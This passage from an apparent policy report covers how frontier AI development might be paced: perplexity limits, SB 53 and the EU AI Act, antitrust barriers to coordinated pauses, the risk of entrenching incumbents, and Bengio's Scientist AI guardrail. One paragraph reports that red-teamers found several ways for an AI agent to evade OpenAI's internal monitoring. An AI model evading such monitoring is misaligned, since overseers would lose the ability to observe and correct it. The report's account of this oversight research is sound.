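(2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3) = 4

so it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, and a limit would forbid going below a certain score without proven safeguards.

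Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous system.

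The objection is serious, but it applies to this measure and not to limits in general. A limit on the compute used for research, as in Gan's model, would be harder to get around this way, but it would need inspectors who could see how each firm used its chips.

### What is binding so far?

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Voluntary; the evaluators have started work |
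| White House accord | Its six signatories | Voluntary |
| Amodei's five principles | US frontier developers | Proposal for a law |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers that agree to them | Proposal |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Law, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

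SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's implementation choices to affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad. Neither SB 53 nor the EU law sets a speed for AI progress, although the European Commission can restrict the sale of a model that breaks the rules.

The firms' conduct since September has been mixed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, two weeks before Altman and Brockman proposed their limits.

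OpenAI had also given two outside researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, extensive access to its system for monitoring AI agents inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and METR published the results in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Outside scrutiny seems to have improved safety at OpenAI, but there is little sign that either company has released models more slowly.

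On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

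California's main consumer law, the Unfair Competition Law, lets a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice. But a private plaintiff must have already lost money or property because of the practice, so the risk of a future catastrophe isn't enough. Nonprofits have one way around this, because the state's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation may sometimes count the resources it spent opposing a practice as its loss. Even so, a judge would probably hesitate to halt an industry this large under a general consumer law. If the nonprofits won, the order would bind five competitors at once, which no firm's own promise can do.

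### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

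The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause similar models until the danger is under control. Felstead's analysis of the possible versions comes down to this:

| Design | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each firm decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
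| Each firm signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate, because one firm's failed test still limits another firm's output |
| The firms sign a pausing agreement with one another | High |
| A law requires firms to stop at certain thresholds | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Firms need commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties to make a pause work. These features would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

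Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation and treble damages, under which firms that cost their customers $1 billion would owe $3 billion. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

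European law raises the same problem more explicitly. The agreements it forbids include those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment." In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The case shows that engineers from rival companies will not necessarily use their meetings to make products safer.

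### The exemption and the case against it

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration used the phrase to mean that the companies want to keep competitors out. A much narrower bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would cover only the sharing of information about threats, Mills reports, so it would not protect an agreement to slow down.

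Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". They instead propose a structure for safety talks until Washington shows real leadership. They warn that, whatever the executives' motives, an exempt group of firms could agree to delay a cheaper model or stagger their launches and describe either decision as a safety measure. Outsiders would have trouble disproving that claim because the firms hold most of the evidence about their own models.

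Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has doubted the companies' sincerity because they ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. But a firm that wanted everyone to slow down could consistently ask for both, since it would prefer a law and would need an exemption to make a private agreement if no law came. Ferguson's suspicion makes more sense if a company lobbies harder for the exemption than for the law.

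An exemption may be less necessary than this debate suggests. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves considerable room for joint safety work. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A 1984 law limits damages for joint research that companies have registered with the government. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can authorise voluntary agreements for national defence, which participants can cite as a defence against antitrust claims.

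These routes suit shared tests and warnings about attacks better than a halt to product releases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors in mid-November whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. Felstead favours clearer guidance from the two federal agencies and a narrow mechanism for safety, but no general exemption. The cleanest solution would be an act of Congress that made pauses compulsory, because it would remove the antitrust problem and leave elected officials to decide what is safe.

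### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Critics with different perspectives suspect that it would. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. Mills names Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, as a critic of the leading firms' proposals. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the executives' talk of apocalypse a misdirection and complains that they act like passive witnesses to a danger someone else should prevent.

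The objection is strongest where rules impose a fixed cost. Suppose audits and evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would at that rate spend less than 0.1% of its annual revenue on them. A start-up with annual revenue of $200 million would spend 25%. If a licence to train large models also required a long safety record, no newcomer could qualify.

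Amodei's defenders answer that he wants to exempt small firms. A Lawfare article notes that he repeatedly asks legislators to reduce the burden on young companies that are not working at the frontier. SB 53 already does something similar by applying its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such exemptions protect firms while they stay small but give less help to one that wants to overtake Anthropic.

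Unlike a fixed cost, a speed limit might even hurt the leaders. The best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December. If the leaders stopped improving and their followers didn't, the lead would soon disappear and customers would have little reason to pay extra. A pause could also leave room for more firms. The hypothetical market described earlier had room for four competitors. If its sales doubled while a speed limit held the training cost constant, it would have room for eight.

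The opposite would happen if the limit also kept followers below the leaders. This would freeze the current ranking, and the leaders could collect revenue without paying for the next generation of models. Whether pacing entrenches incumbents therefore depends on whether the rule caps capability at a level everyone may reach or restricts who may work near that level.

### Fewer firms or more?

A small group can keep an agreement more easily than a large one. A standard result in economics shows why. Suppose n firms restrain themselves and share a yearly profit of 1 unit equally, so each earns 1/n. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit for a year, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Let d be what a unit of profit next year is worth to a firm today. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth (1/n) / (1 − d), and breaking it is worth 1, so a firm keeps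 it when

d ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms will keep the agreement if they value next year's profit at least 50% as much as this year's. The threshold rises to 67% for three firms and would be 92% for the thirteen developers listed at the beginning of this report.

Economists use this model to explain price-fixing, but it applies equally well to firms slowing down for safety, so the same small group that could agree to slow down could also agree to raise prices. Breaking up the largest developers would make both kinds of agreement harder.

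The model assumes that the other firms can punish one that cheats. They could not do so if the cheating firm used recursive self-improvement to gain a permanent lead, and then even two firms might fail to hold back. In that case, inspectors would matter more than the number of firms, because they could discover a violation before the lead became decisive.

A pact among the three American leaders also wouldn't cover their Chinese competitors. At the current rate of progress, a pause of more than about three months might let the best Chinese models catch up. Followers might slow down too without a stronger model to imitate, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to keep Chinese firms behind. But the more a slowdown depends on such controls, the less reason China's government has to join it.

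More firms would spread power over prices, jobs and information among more owners, but in most versions of the racing model they would also make the race more dangerous. A government can avoid part of this dilemma by setting the limits itself, since competitors don't need to trust one another to obey the same law. But this gives the government more power over AI, which is also dangerous if nobody can hold the government to account.

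### Measures aimed at the structure of the industry

Competition policy mostly changes who builds AI and who profits from it. It has less influence on how fast AI improves.

| Measure | What it could change | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Control of mergers and partnerships | Who owns and supplies developers | Small, or faster if more rivals survive |
| Interoperability | How easily customers can switch | Probably faster |
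| Public compute | Who can study and train models | Small at present budgets |
| Procurement | What firms must offer to win public contracts | Small |
| Funding for other kinds of AI | Which systems exist | Small at first |

A US case against Google shows how awkward the first of these can be. In 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The Justice Department first asked him to make Google sell its investments in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that it needed the money, and in March 2025 the department dropped the demand because of possible unintended consequences. A forced sale would have made Anthropic more independent of Google, which is also its competitor, but might have left Anthropic unable to compete.

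In his 2025 remedy, Mehta also barred Google from exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed. The remedy makes it harder for Google to use its control of search to gain control of AI assistants, but it doesn't limit what Google may build.

European cases also focus on access. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's policy on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp, and another into whether Google unfairly used publishers' articles and YouTube videos for its AI. In a private lawsuit in Texas, Musk's companies accuse Apple and OpenAI of harming competition by building ChatGPT into the iPhone.

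Interoperability, which lets products from different companies work together, would help customers most where switching is hard, as with personal agents. But developers would then have to work harder to keep their users, and might release new versions sooner.

Public compute could reduce the firms' influence over research. In 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters that they had trained on a public supercomputer. They published the data and methods as well as the parameters, so outsiders can study how Apertus acquired its faults, which they can't do with Claude or ChatGPT. But Apertus was well behind the frontier. The European Union has announced a €20 billion fund for several much larger computing centres, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, but OpenAI alone planned to spend about twice that amount on compute in 2026.

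Governments also buy AI. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House told US agencies to avoid depending on one supplier and to ask for data they could move elsewhere. Such conditions can spread beyond government if suppliers find it easier to offer everyone the same version. Agencies get little leverage from price, since in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies at $1 for a year.

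### Paying for a different kind of AI

Public or charitable money could also support systems that companies have little reason to build. The best-known proposal is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would develop theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would give explicit estimates of uncertainty. The system would have no goals and would not act in the world.

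Bengio and colleagues hope Scientist AI can speed up science. It could also act as a guardrail for agents made by others. For example, before an agent ran a command on a hospital's computers, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the command would cause serious harm, and block it if the estimate exceeded a set threshold. The estimate would have to be reliable even for an agent cleverer than any Scientist AI had seen, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

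Like Aguirre's tools, Scientist AI would have to compete with agents that complete tasks themselves. Using it as a guardrail for those agents might avoid this problem. Companies that sell agents need their customers' trust, so they could buy Scientist AI to add to their products rather than replace them.

Money is the more immediate obstacle. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system, and it started in June 2025 with about $30 million. OpenAI plans to spend that much on compute every five hours or so in 2026. LawZero can test the idea on small models, but to build a guardrail that can interpret the behaviour of frontier agents, it would probably need to start from another developer's open-weight model or get much more funding from a government.
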